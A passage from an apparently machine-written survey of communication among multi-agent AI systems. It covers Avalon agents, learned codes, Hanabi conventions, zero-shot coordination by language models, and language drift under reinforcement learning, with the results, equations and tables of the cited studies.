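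GRAIL proposes or approves a team only if it assigns every member a more than 50% probability of being loyal, except that it always approves the first team. The language model writes GRAIL's messages from the same probabilities, with instructions to sound like a college student and not to mention the numbers.

### What listening added

Teams of four GRAIL agents played 20 games against each of four pairs of spies and won 75% of them on average. One pair chose its actions at random, and without it the average is 68%. Against all four pairs, teams of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, won 71%, which is three fewer games out of 80. GRAIL therefore gets about the same result with a much smaller model, but it isn't clearly better.

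The researchers removed either the language model's adjustments or the graph to see what each part contributed. Each figure in the table comes from 40 games.

| Llama 3.1 model | Full GRAIL | Graph only | Language adjustments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion parameters | 98% | 60% | 42% |
| 70 billion | 72% | 60% | 18% |
| 8 billion | 78% | 62% | 2% |

(The paper's text gives 75% instead of 62% for the graph alone with the smallest model.) The column for language adjustments alone is an unfair test of what a language model can infer, because that setup allows only three levels of suspicion. Comparing the full system with the graph alone is more useful. With the largest model, adding the adjustments won 15 more games out of 40, which is too many to attribute to chance. With the other two models, it won five or six more, which could be due to chance.

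The adjustments may have carried information from outside the chat, so the difference of 38 percentage points may not come from listening to the chat alone. The graph includes only approved teams, so the language model was GRAIL's only source of evidence about rejected proposals. The model was also instructed to consider suspicious voting.

The agents may have recognized one another by their writing style. The four loyal agents used the same prompts, and the spies used different ones. The researchers report that GRAIL's messages were repetitive and that its agents quickly worked out one another's roles. If they did so by recognizing style, the style worked like the secret password that hidden-role theory rules out.

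Another reason for doubt is that the team won more often without its agents' beliefs becoming much more accurate. With the largest model, the adjustments raised the win rate from 60% to 98% but the beliefs' F1 score only from 0.80 to 0.86. With the medium-sized model, the team also won more often, even though the F1 score fell from 0.79 to 0.75. Perhaps agents that read the same chat adjusted their beliefs in the same direction and so voted together more often, but nobody tested this.

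The agents in the graph-only version still sent messages based on their beliefs but ignored the replies, so the comparison measures what listening adds for agents that already speak. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a version that listens without speaking, which would show what GRAIL's own messages contribute.

In the closest available test, the researchers replayed recorded games with different values of *β*, the weight given to chat, and recalculated the agents' beliefs without changing what the players had said. Raising *β* from 0.05 to 0.25 cut the accuracy score from 0.89 to 0.76 with the smallest language model, while the score with the largest stayed between 0.88 and 0.90. An agent should therefore give chat more weight only if its language model is good at reading it. The researchers tuned *β* to suit the language model without training the model further, whereas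 a project on the game Among Us trained its model to identify the impostor from the discussion.

Results from mixed teams hint that GRAIL's messages are not very persuasive. Replacing one of four older ReCon agents with a GRAIL agent raised the number of wins only from 8 to 9 out of 40, and a persuasive speaker should have helped its teammates more than that. Three GRAIL agents and one ReCon agent won 26 out of 40, but GRAIL agents cast most of the loyal votes on that team, so the wins may not have come from persuasion.

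### GRAIL with and against people

In the human study, two people played as spies against one human Resistance player and three agents. Fifteen groups each played one game with GRAIL and one with agents run by OpenAI's o4-mini, in varying order. The participants were students, and nobody told them that some players were programs. The Resistance won 10 of the 15 games with GRAIL (67%) and 4 of 15 with o4-mini (27%). The difference has a p-value of 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

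This is good evidence that a language agent with explicit beliefs can beat inexperienced human spies. It is weaker evidence that the beliefs made the difference, because o4-mini was a poor comparison, having won only 40% of its games against other agents. The researchers ruled out DeepSeek-R1 because it responded too slowly and unreliably for live play. GRAIL's beliefs were also less certain with people than with agents, and the language adjustments changed them more, which suggests that human chat contains clues that the game record lacks.

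Participants rated GRAIL's comments as more helpful than those of human Resistance players, but only the spies rated those humans. The people on GRAIL's side could compare it only with o4-mini. They rated GRAIL's comments 3.69 out of 5 and o4-mini's 3.40, a gap smaller than its standard error of almost 0.4. The researchers say that GRAIL often failed to explain its reasoning persuasively, even when its decisions were sound.

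## Emergent communication: agents that learn their own codes

Avalocution and GRAIL both communicate in English because their designers gave them a language and a way to connect it to their beliefs. Designers can instead give agents a channel with no language, reward them when the team does well, and let them learn how to use the channel. This is emergent communication, in which signals acquire meaning through learning. If agents could invent a code that served them as well as English, there would be less reason to tie their messages to a belief table.

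### A game with two good codes

The simplest setting is a signaling game, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A sender knows something that a receiver needs to know, but can only send signals that have no meaning yet. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviews 181 publications on languages that artificial agents develop and credits Lewis's game with shaping the field.

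*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) uses a version called Cat & Dog, which has two states and two signals. Alice sees a cat or a dog, with equal probability. Bob can't see the animal, but he can see a light that Alice may turn on or leave off. The team gets 10 points if Bob names the animal correctly and loses 10 if he doesn't.

| | Bob takes "on" to mean cat | Bob takes "on" to mean dog |
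|---|---|---|
| Alice turns the light on for a cat | +10 | −10 |
| Alice turns the light on for a dog | −10 | +10 |

Either code works perfectly if both players use it. If they use different codes, Bob is wrong every time, which is worse than guessing. The payoffs don't favor either code.

Alice also has a safer option. She can pay 5 points to remove the wall between them, which lets Bob see the animal and leaves the team with 5. (She can also end the game for 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess for half a point.) Suppose both players come from a population in which a share *p* uses the first code and everyone else uses the second. Signaling then earns, on average,

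$$10\,(2p-1)^2$$

This beats the safe 5 points only if more than about 85% of the population uses the same code.

Two learners who start by choosing at random can still find a code. If Alice turns the light on for a cat and Bob guesses cat, the reward makes both choices more likely next time, and a small lead for one code tends to grow. Another pair running the same program may end up with the opposite code. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that learning can also stall, because a useful signal earns a reward only if the receiver already interprets it correctly. Otherwise the sender learns to stop sending it.

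### Letting the listener's errors correct the speaker

In the same paper, Foerster and colleagues compare two ways of learning what to send. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), a message is another action. Each agent has a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow each action and each message. The agent usually picks the action and message with the highest estimates, then corrects its estimates using the reward it receives. The speaker learns whether a message was useful only through the team's reward.

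In differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), the speaker also gets feedback from inside the listener's network. During training, the message is a number that feeds directly into that network. After the listener acts, the program calculates how the listener's prediction error would have changed if the number had been slightly higher, and uses the answer to adjust the speaker:

$$\frac{\partial E_{\text{listener}}}{\partial \theta_{\text{speaker}}}=\frac{\partial E_{\text{listener}}}{\partial \hat m}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat m}{\partial \theta_{\text{speaker}}}$$

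Here *E* is the listener's error, *θ* is the adjustable weights in the speaker's network, and *m̂* is the message the listener receives. The first factor on the right measures how the message affects the error, and the second measures how the speaker's weights affect the message.

The calculation needs messages that can vary smoothly, but the agents may send only single bits once training is over. DIAL therefore treats the speaker's output *m* differently in the two phases:

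$$\hat m=\begin{cases}\text{logistic}(m+\varepsilon)&\text{in training}\\[2pt]1\text{ if }m>0,\text{ otherwise }0&\text{in play}\end{cases}$$

The logistic function maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *ε* is random noise. The noise blurs messages in the middle of the range, so the speaker learns to send values close to 0 or 1. Rounding these values during play therefore loses very little information.

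The feedback matters most when a message is useful only in combination with something the listener knows. Suppose the speaker and the listener each see a random bit, and the team wins a point if the listener's action fits both bits and loses one if it doesn't. Until the listener has learned to use the message, wins and losses cancel out no matter what the speaker sends, so RIAL gives the speaker no reason to prefer one message to another. DIAL's feedback depends on what the listener saw and did in each case, so it doesn't cancel out.

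The researchers tried both methods on a riddle about prisoners. Each day a warden takes a random prisoner to a room with a light switch, their only means of communication. They all go free if one of them correctly announces that everybody has visited the room. With three prisoners, both methods found an optimal strategy within 5,000 games. With four, RIAL did no better than agents without a channel unless all the prisoners shared one network, and DIAL with a shared network did best.

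In another game, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to name the other's digit. They could exchange one bit per step. Four bits arrived in time to be useful, which is enough for 16 different messages. RIAL failed to learn this game, while DIAL learned to play optimally, using a binary code for the ten digits.

CommNet passes even more information between agents. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, had each agent receive the average of the other agents' internal states:

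$$c_j=\frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k\neq j}h_k$$

There are *J* agents, and *h*ₖ is a list of numbers inside agent *k*'s network. The same kind of feedback passes through this average during training. In one test, five agents from a pool of 500 each pulled one of five levers at the same moment, and their score was the share of levers that at least one agent pulled. They scored 0.94 with the channel and 0.59 without it. Agents pulling levers at random would average 0.67, so comparing with 0.59 overstates the gain.

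The second test used simulated cars that could see only the squares next to them. The best version without communication had a collision in 9.4% of its runs through a road junction, and CommNet cut that to 1.6%. When the cars had to send symbols instead of lists of numbers, the rate was 8.4%, only slightly lower than without communication.

RIAL, DIAL and CommNet have no table of beliefs, and their messages take on whatever meanings raise the team's reward. DIAL and CommNet also need access to every agent's network during training, so neither can be trained this way with a human listener. Agents may not use a channel they are given, so *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls for evidence both that their messages are informative and that listeners respond to them.

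### Codes that people can't read

Agents can succeed at a task using a code that doesn't resemble human language. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) had agents play a game with photographs of 463 kinds of object. A sender and a receiver saw the same two photographs, but only the sender knew which was the target. The sender sent one symbol, and the receiver had to pick the target. The agents succeeded in 99 to 100% of games, but some senders used only two of the 100 available symbols.

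Two symbols are enough because the sender only has to distinguish one photograph from the other. It could use one symbol for the photograph that looks more alive and the other for the one that looks less alive. The researchers found that the two-symbol codes roughly separated living things from objects. A person who saw only the symbol would have learned almost nothing about the photograph.

In a variant meant to make the code more readable, the sender spent half its training labeling photographs with their ordinary names. It then used 88 symbols in the game instead of 38, and a measure of how often objects with the same symbol belonged to the same human category rose from 41% to 70%. Using more symbols raises this measure automatically, but its lead over a random assignment of symbols also grew, from 23 to 37 percentage points.

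In a follow-up, the agents played with different photographs, most of which didn't show anything the sender had learned to name. People who saw the sender's words picked the right photograph 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sender chose "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten people picked the right photograph.

A code can also fail on new combinations of familiar properties. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017), one agent, A-Bot, saw an object with one of four colors, one of four shapes and one of four styles, and another, Q-Bot, had to find out two of these properties in two rounds of questions and answers. The agents performed almost perfectly on the objects they trained with. When each had 64 symbols, however, A-Bot mostly ignored the questions and memorized pairs of symbols for each object.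 On objects they hadn't trained with, Q-Bot was right only 25.6% of the time.

The code was still unreadable when Q-Bot had three symbols, one for each property, and A-Bot had twelve, one for each value. A-Bot's second symbol had no fixed meaning without the first. Individual symbols acquired fixed meanings only when the researchers cut A-Bot's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. After that, when Q-Bot asked about color, the answer "1" always meant blue.

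Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, put gentler pressure on the language of agents in a simulated two-dimensional world. Each agent had a private goal, such as getting another agent to go to the green landmark, and all of them shared one reward. They could use up to 20 symbols but were penalized for using rare ones. On new test cases, their average reward was −0.392 with communication and −0.920 without it (higher is better).

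The agents developed separate symbols for actions, landmarks and one another, and combined them into short messages. They sent "go to" before naming the landmark, so the listener could start moving toward the middle of the landmarks before the name arrived. When there was only one landmark, they didn't develop a symbol for it. When the researchers turned off the symbols but let agents see where others were looking, the agents pointed with their gaze. If an agent could neither see nor hear its partner, the partner pushed it to the goal.

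One part of their training comes close to grounding language in beliefs. In the more complex worlds, each listener also had to guess the other agents' private goals, and the team lost reward in proportion to the squared error of those guesses. This encouraged speakers to send messages that made those goals clear, as well as messages that helped complete the task. But the listeners didn't use their guesses to choose actions, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent could do with such a belief.

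### When the agents' interests conflict

The agents in all of these teams shared one reward, unlike Avalon's five players. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), two agents negotiated how to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew only its own values for the items, and both got nothing if they failed to agree within a limit that varied from 4 to 10 turns. Depending on the condition, they could exchange symbols with no preset meaning, see each other's proposed divisions, do both or do neither. The table gives their combined reward as a share of the maximum.

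| Agents | No communication | Symbols only | Symbols and proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rewarded for its own share | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both rewarded for the total | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Selfish agents gained nothing from the symbols. Their messages mostly repeated a single symbol, and they took turns getting everything. They did better when they could also see proposals, which became binding once the other agent accepted. Agents rewarded for their combined total used the symbols, although they had little room to improve.

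Crawford and Sobel's result in the theory of cheap talk allows for vague but honest claims when interests partly overlap, as they do between two agents that value different items. A useful code may therefore have existed that the selfish agents didn't find, so their failure may not support the theory, although Cao and colleagues think it does. The agents that shared a reward also did worse with both channels than with symbols alone. Under Pynadath and Tambe's theorem, free communication can't hurt an ideal team, but learners can fail to make good use of information that would help them.

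The result still suggests a risk in training Avalon players from scratch to communicate. If spies' messages mislead about as often as loyal players' messages help, a listener may learn to ignore everyone before anyone learns to say something useful. But Peters and colleagues suggest that some competition may be vital for robust communication, for example so that agents learn to detect lies.

### A public plan that gives actions their meaning

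The Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD) is the closest early evidence that a shared belief helps agents signal. Its agents play Hanabi, in which two players who can't see their own cards try to lay out cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. They can't chat, but they can use a limited supply of tokens to give hints about each other's cards. They learn to signal with both these hints and their other moves.

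A public belief creates a difficulty for an agent that relies on it, because it leaves out what the agent alone can see. Foerster and colleagues solve this with a public plan. The program uses the public belief to choose a complete list of instructions, with one action for each thing the next player might privately see. That player looks up what they actually see and takes the action on the list. Everyone then updates the belief:

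$$B'(f)\;\propto\;B(f)\;\mathbb{1}\{\text{plan}(f)=u\}$$

*B*(*f*) is the public probability that the player saw *f*, and *u* is the action they took. The last factor is 1 if the plan assigns that action to *f* and 0 otherwise. So the update removes every possibility in which the player would have acted differently.

Tiny Hanabi, a small game from the same work, shows how this works. The first player holds card 1 or card 2 and plays A, B or C. The second player sees that move and then also plays A, B or C. If the plan is to play C with card 1 and A with card 2, the second player can identify the card from the move, and the team can earn 10 points. If the plan is to play B with either card, the move reveals nothing and the team can count on only 8. C reveals card 1 because the first player would have played a different move with card 2.

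Choosing whole plans also helps with learning. An agent must try different actions to learn, but random actions make its signals unreliable. BAD can try different plans while following each one exactly, and both players choose the same plan because they share a random seed.

Full two-player Hanabi has about 6.2 × 10¹³ possible pairs of starting hands, far too many for a complete table like DeepRole's. BAD stores separate probabilities for each card and updates them by sampling possible hands, 3,000 at a time during training and 20,000 in the final test. Treating the cards separately is an approximation, since finding out about one card also changes what the others could be.

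### What the belief added in Hanabi

BAD averaged 24.174 points over 100,000 test games, a record for two players at the time. The researchers compared it with FireFlower, the best hand-written program they knew of, and with two other learned agents. These two agents received beliefs about the cards based on hints and card counts. They had to learn what a partner's choice of action implied, using a recurrent network, which is a neural network that carries a memory from turn to turn.

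| Player | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| FireFlower | 23.37 | 52.6% |
| Recurrent network, simple card beliefs | 23.62 | 36.5% |
| Recurrent network, more consistent card beliefs | 23.92 | 47.5% |
| BAD | 24.17 | 58.6% |

The best known score for players who cheat by looking at their own cards is 24.9. BAD therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between the better recurrent network and that score. The gain is small in points, but with standard errors of about 0.004, it is much too large to be chance.

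The comparison comes close to testing the third claim, that tying communication to beliefs adds something beyond having each separately. All three learned agents had some explicit beliefs and could give the same hints, but only BAD explicitly calculated what each action revealed under a plan that both players knew. BAD also chose its actions differently, by selecting whole plans, so the belief update may not explain the entire gain.

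BAD's players got about 40% of their information about their cards from conventions. In one especially powerful convention, a hint about red or yellow cards usually meant that the partner should play their newest card, and the partner did so more than 80% of the time. BAD sometimes even tried to play a card that didn't fit, losing a life to send a message.

This evidence comes from a fully cooperative game. In Avalon, the Assassin would also know the public plan and could use the same update to look for Merlin.

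### Why a private code fails with a new partner

A person playing with BAD would take the hint "your second card is red" as information about the second card, but BAD might be using it to signal "play your newest card". Because the person hasn't seen the plan, BAD's belief about what they learned from the hint would be wrong.

Researchers measure this problem by comparing self-play, in which agents play with copies of themselves, with cross-play, in which they play with separately trained or different partners. In zero-shot coordination, agents must do well in cross-play without having practiced together or agreed on a code in advance. Their developers may agree on a general training method, but not on how to play a particular game.

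Other-play is a training method from 2020 for finding strategies that don't depend on arbitrary labels. In Cat & Dog, this means swapping "cat" and "dog" for one of the players in half the training games. Any fixed code then earns 10 points half the time and loses 10 the other half, for an average of zero. Removing the wall still earns 5, so the agent learns to remove it.

Off-belief learning, from 2021, has an agent interpret its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, so only their direct consequences count as evidence. Bob would learn nothing from the light and would take half a point rather than guess. Alice can then expect 0.5 points from signaling, 1 from ending the game and 5 from removing the wall, so she removes the wall. In Hanabi, an agent that reasoned this way would take a red hint to mean only that certain cards are red.

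BAD gets extra information out of an action by assuming that both players know the plan, while off-belief learning gives up that information so that its beliefs don't depend on a plan the partner may not share. This doesn't have to lower scores much. According to Hayler and colleagues, the best methods for zero-shot coordination now score more than 24 points in Hanabi, close to what BAD scored when paired with a copy of itself.

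For the same reason, researchers should test a talking DeepRole with new partners. Copies that train together can settle on almost any code, so sentences with clear definitions may give them no advantage in self-play. The advantage should appear with new partners, who can understand "player 3 is probably a spy" without having trained with the speaker.

### Language models with new partners

Language models start with a shared language, which the agents of 2016 to 2021 lacked. In 2026, Hayler and colleagues reported that this often isn't enough for them to coordinate. They tested models in small cooperative games, where some models chose each move from a written description of the game and others wrote a program that could play both roles. They instructed the models to aim to do well with independent partners.

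The table shows results for programs written by five models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The last row is for a version of Tiny Hanabi that the researchers changed so that two opposite codes can each earn 10 points.

| Game | Safe option | Program with itself | Programs by different models | Different models with shared advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | 5 | 9.75 | −0.51 | 4.46 |
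| Tiny Hanabi, one best code | 8 | 9.48 | 6.48 | 6.55 |
| Tiny Hanabi, two good codes | 8 | 9.87 | 9.53 | 7.10 |

In Cat & Dog, the programs were almost perfect when paired with themselves, but when paired with one another they did about as badly as if Bob had guessed. Even separate programs by the same model averaged only 2.41 together. Many programs relied on the order of the words but used different orders. Some put "on" first and matched it with "cat", while others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and matched "cat" with "off". Alphabetical order also wouldn't be a dependable rule across languages, since in German the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*).

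The order of the labels helped in the game with two good codes. Nearly all the programs matched A with card 1 and C with card 2, which earned more than the safe option. Older methods that ignore the labels would have earned only 8 points. But in the original Tiny Hanabi, only the reverse code can earn 10 points every time. Some programs chose that code and others followed alphabetical order, so on average they earned less than they would have by playing safe.

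Models that chose their own moves had similar trouble. In one failed game of Cat & Dog, Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on for a cat, while GPT-5.2 treated the light as the natural signal for a dog. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy could make coordination worse. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time without this information, but only about 5% of the time with it. Otherwise it turned the light on for both animals, so Bob could not use the light to tell them apart.

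More reasoning helped some newer models. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low reasoning effort, but did so in 74% of trials at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in at most 11% of trials, well below the older GPT-5.2. Stronger models have come out since, but greater general ability didn't reliably improve coordination in these tests.

Full Hanabi remains difficult for language models too. Hayler and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which the strongest models averaged about 15 points when paired with different models, compared with more than 20 for experienced people. In their own tests on a smaller version of the game, some players assumed that a hint about a card meant it would be safe to play at some point, but their partners hadn't meant that. The players agreed on the literal meaning of the hint but not on what it implied. Avalon agents could have the same problem if a speaker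 says "player 3 might be a spy" as a request to reject the team and the listener doesn't take it as one.

The shared advice in the table's last column is to avoid any move that relies on an arbitrary convention. It raised scores in Cat & Dog almost to the safe score, but it also discouraged the programs from using the word order that had worked in Tiny Hanabi. It also lowered scores in a ten-round version of Cat & Dog, where players have time to build a code together. Playing with copies of themselves without the advice, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points out of 100 and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With the advice, both got exactly 50, because they gave up points to reveal the answer in every round. Building a code during play would be harder in Avalon, where players seldom find out before the end whether an accusation was true.

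## Training language models to speak and listen

Agents that invent a code during training have trouble with partners who didn't help invent it. Language models start with a language that people already share, so reinforcement learning only has to teach them to pick remarks that help the team and to work out what a teammate's remarks reveal about the hidden facts. But a reward for winning gives them no reason to keep using English the way everyone else does.

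### Good English isn't enough

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, separate what to say from how to say it. In their game, a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener has to pick it out. To see how much the choice of caption matters, they had people play with captions that other people had already written in ordinary English. When the pictures were similar, listeners found the right one 81% of the time with a random caption, and 97% of the time when the speaker saw both pictures and chose the caption.

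They built a similar artificial speaker. Its captioning model learns from human captions and then stays fixed. The model writes 20 captions for each picture, and a separate component, trained on the listener's success, picks one. The reward can't damage the grammar because it trains only the component that picks. With human listeners, this speaker did better than versions in which the reward could change the captioning model. Avalocution also chooses among sentences it can't alter, but West and Fendt wrote its rules for choosing by hand.

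Agents can also alternate between imitating human examples and playing with each other for reward. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) call this supervised self-play in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*. They found that starting with the examples works better. In one small test, agents needed words for ten things but saw examples for only four. Agents that learned from the examples first then made sensible guesses about other words during self-play. When agents invented their own code first, the examples corrected only the words they covered.

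Agents trained with the same examples and reward can still learn different languages. When Lowe and colleagues trained 50 agents on the same 10,000 examples from different random starting points, some pairs understood each other much better than others. Training a single student to imitate a population of agents gave better results in their picture game.

### How a reward wears down a language

Language drift is the loss of ordinary meaning or grammar when agents that began with a human language are trained only for task success. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) give examples of several kinds in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*. Agents can lose grammar, so that "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?" Words can change meaning, as when agents used "an old teaching" for an old man. Agents' actions can also stop matching their words, as when an agent agrees to one trade and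 then makes another.

The researchers measured drift with two agents, one that translates French into English and one that translates that English into German. The reward depended only on the German, but they also had correct English translations to compare with the first agent's messages. The table gives changes in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a correct translation. The agents started at 15.7 for German and 29.4 for English.

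| Training | Change in German | Change in English |
|---|---|---|
| English writer frozen | +5.3 | 0 |
| Reward only | +11.3 | −10.2 |
| Reward plus heavily weighted human examples | +9.0 | no loss |
| Seeded iterated learning | +12.6 | no loss |

With reward alone, the German got much better while the English degraded into repeated words and made-up words such as "cfighting". The second agent had learned to understand its partner's bad English. Limiting the length of the English messages slowed the drift but didn't stop it.

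Seeded iterated learning works in short cycles. Each cycle begins by copying the current agent, called the student, to make a teacher, and training the teacher on the reward for a while. The teacher then writes messages for many practice sentences, and the student learns to imitate them. This student starts the next cycle. Limiting the student's training steps favors regular patterns over the teacher's new quirks. In most cycles, the student's English was more normal than the teacher's. When the researchers stopped the cycles and continued with ordinary reward training, the English deteriorated quickly.

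Another remedy, now common with language models, is a penalty for leaving the base model's distribution. The agent is trained on

$$r-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\pi_0(a\mid h)}$$

where *r* is the reward, *π* is the probability that the trained model gives to word *a* after history *h*, and *π*₀ is the probability under the original model. A word that has become ten times as likely as it used to be costs the agent 2.3*λ*. If *λ* is too small, the language drifts, and if it is too large, the agent learns little.

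Agents can produce natural-sounding English without using words in their usual sense. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) reports that rewarding agents for natural-sounding text made them overuse common grammatical words. Adding a requirement that the text match a picture best preserved grammar and meaning, and gave the best communication. An Avalon agent could drift in a similar way by saying "player 3 is a spy" whenever it wants the others to reject a team. A fluency check would miss this, but comparing the sentence with the speaker's belief table would reveal it, so the table could help preserve meaning in Avalon as the pictures did in translation.

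### Drift in reasoning models

Language drift is still a problem. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) study models that write out their reasoning and are rewarded only for a correct final answer. They prove that this reward does not limit how far the reasoning can drift from human language, whereas training a model to imitate a fixed set of examples does limit the drift.

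They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, but this doesn't establish that strong agents must become unreadable. Their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, and people sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that was always right would count as infinitely far from human language. Sullivan and Koller reply that if people's usual reasoning leads to a wrong answer, a model that writes the same reasoning before a right answer must mean something different by it. But the model could instead write better reasoning in plain English.

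The experiments used three small models and school math problems. To measure readability, they showed part of a model's reasoning to other models and asked them to guess its final answer. The problems were hard for two of the models, and for these, reward training made the reasoning less readable than imitation did. Separately trained copies of those two models were also worse at reading each other's reasoning. The third model could already solve most of the problems, and its reasoning stayed about as readable.

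Similar drift in language could be a problem for teams of agents trained separately. Private reasoning doesn't have to make sense to another agent, but a message to a teammate earns no reward if the teammate can't understand it. Whether training rewards drift in messages therefore depends on whether the listener can learn the new usage too.

### Tying learned signals to English

Agents that start without a language can be pulled toward one as they learn. LangGround, which Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, describe, uses a language model as a source of examples. Language-model agents first play a cooperative game and talk to each other in English. Small reinforcement-learning agents then learn the same game, sending one another lists of 256 numbers. Each time an agent sends a list *c*,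 the program looks up what a language model said in the same situation and adds a penalty:

$$L=L_{\text{RL}}+\lambda\,\big[1-\cos(c,\,c_h)\big]$$

Here *L*_RL is the ordinary reinforcement loss and *c*ₕ is a list of numbers representing the English sentence. The penalty is zero when the two lists point in the same direction. To read a message, a person looks up the English sentence whose list is closest to it, such as "moving down from (0, 3)".

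Li and colleagues tested whether two of these agents could work with a language model they hadn't trained with. The agents hunted prey on a grid or carried out a simulated search and rescue. The table shows the average number of steps to finish, so lower is better.

| Agents working with a language model | Hunt, seeing nearby squares | Hunt, seeing only their own square | Search and rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
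| LangGround | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| Messages not tied to English | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| No messages | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

Each figure comes from 24 games. The gaps between LangGround and the agents with ungrounded messages are all within about one and a half standard errors, and in search and rescue the ungrounded agents were faster. Their messages should have been meaningless to the language model, so it isn't clear that sharing English helped much here.

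The alignment also depended on having many examples. When three-quarters of the situations had English examples, messages in the remaining situations had a similarity of 0.67 to the right English. When only a quarter had examples, the similarity fell to 0.19.

In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025), agents communicate in words. A hand-written program describes each agent's observations in a tiny language, with phrases such as "Prey North". While learning to act, the agents also learn to produce these descriptions and match them with observations. They outperformed agents that invented their own codes in all five cooperative tasks, and their performance fell only moderately when the researchers mixed agents from different training runs. They also responded to messages inserted by a person, usually moving north more often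 after "Prey North".

Agents that learned the language but never sent a message did better than silent agents that hadn't learned it. So learning to describe the world in words helped the agents understand it, apart from any help it gave their partners. Agents that sent their complete observations did worse than those that sent short descriptions, probably because the extra detail was harder to learn from.

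Toquebiau and colleagues' method also outperformed their own version of LangGround, but that version sent four numbers per message instead of 256, so the comparison may be unfair to the original. *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by compressing messages into a small set of symbols and aligning those symbols with human concepts. It reports gains in performance, efficiency and readability.

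These methods tie words to what an agent observes or is about to do, and their tasks don't include anyone who benefits from lying. In Avalon, the important sentences are about who is a spy, which only Merlin and the spies can see.

### Rewarding a change of belief

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on a version of Among Us, a hidden-role game with one impostor and four crewmates. Players move between rooms and receive short text descriptions of what they see. Crewmates win by finishing their tasks or voting out the impostor, and the impostor wins by killing enough crewmates. When someone reports a body, each living player speaks twice, in at most 20 tokens (word fragments) per turn, and then everyone votes.

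Winning is a poor guide to what anyone should have said, because a team can lose even after a helpful message. Sarkar and colleagues therefore measure the crewmates' beliefs before the first message and after each one. They ask every living crewmate whom it would vote out and record the probability the model gives to each player. These answers don't affect the game.

To teach listening, they use the fact that the program knows the impostor's identity. Each crewmate receives the loss

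$$L_{\text{listen}}=-\log\pi(q\mid\tau)$$

where *q* is a vote for the true impostor and *τ* is everything that crewmate has seen and heard. A crewmate who gives the impostor a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39, and one who gives 80% has a loss of 0.22. To reduce the loss, the model has to learn which observations and remarks point to the impostor.

To teach speaking, they reward a crewmate for the change in the living crewmates' summed belief in the true impostor:

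$$r=B_{\text{after}}-B_{\text{before}},\qquad B=\sum_{k}\pi^k(q\mid\tau^k)$$

Suppose Green is the impostor and three crewmates are still alive. Red speaks, truthfully saying that Green was near the body.

| Probability that Green is the impostor | Red | Blue | Yellow | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Red speaks | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| After Red speaks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

Red earns 0.4. If Green then blames Red and the sum falls to 1.1, an impostor in training earns 0.3, because its speaking reward has the opposite sign. Added up over a discussion, the changes equal the total change in belief, so each message gets credit for its own share. (The crewmates' full training objective combines this reward with the listening loss, the rewards for winning and finishing tasks, and a penalty for leaving the base model's language.)

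Of the methods that use language models, this one comes closest to grounding language in beliefs. But its speaking reward depends only on how a sentence changes the listeners' beliefs, not on whether the sentence expresses the speaker's own beliefs.

### Listening helped more than speaking

The model had 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Without training, it won less than 20% of its games, as did a version with 7 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the win rate, but the crewmates still couldn't identify the impostor. Even crewmates that started from a model with this ability soon lost it and voted for everyone with equal probability.

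Adding the listening loss greatly raised the win rate. Crewmates trained with the full method, which also rewards speaking, won about twice as often as those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but the speaking reward contributed little of that gain. Crewmates trained without it already shared their suspicions, and Sarkar and colleagues think that learning to listen had indirectly taught them to speak. This makes sense because the same model listens and speaks, so forming better suspicions also gives it more useful information to share.

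The effect of learning to identify the impostor is even clearer in a separate test without reinforcement learning. After training on the listening loss alone, a model with only 169 million parameters reached an accuracy of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for the original 7-billion-parameter model.

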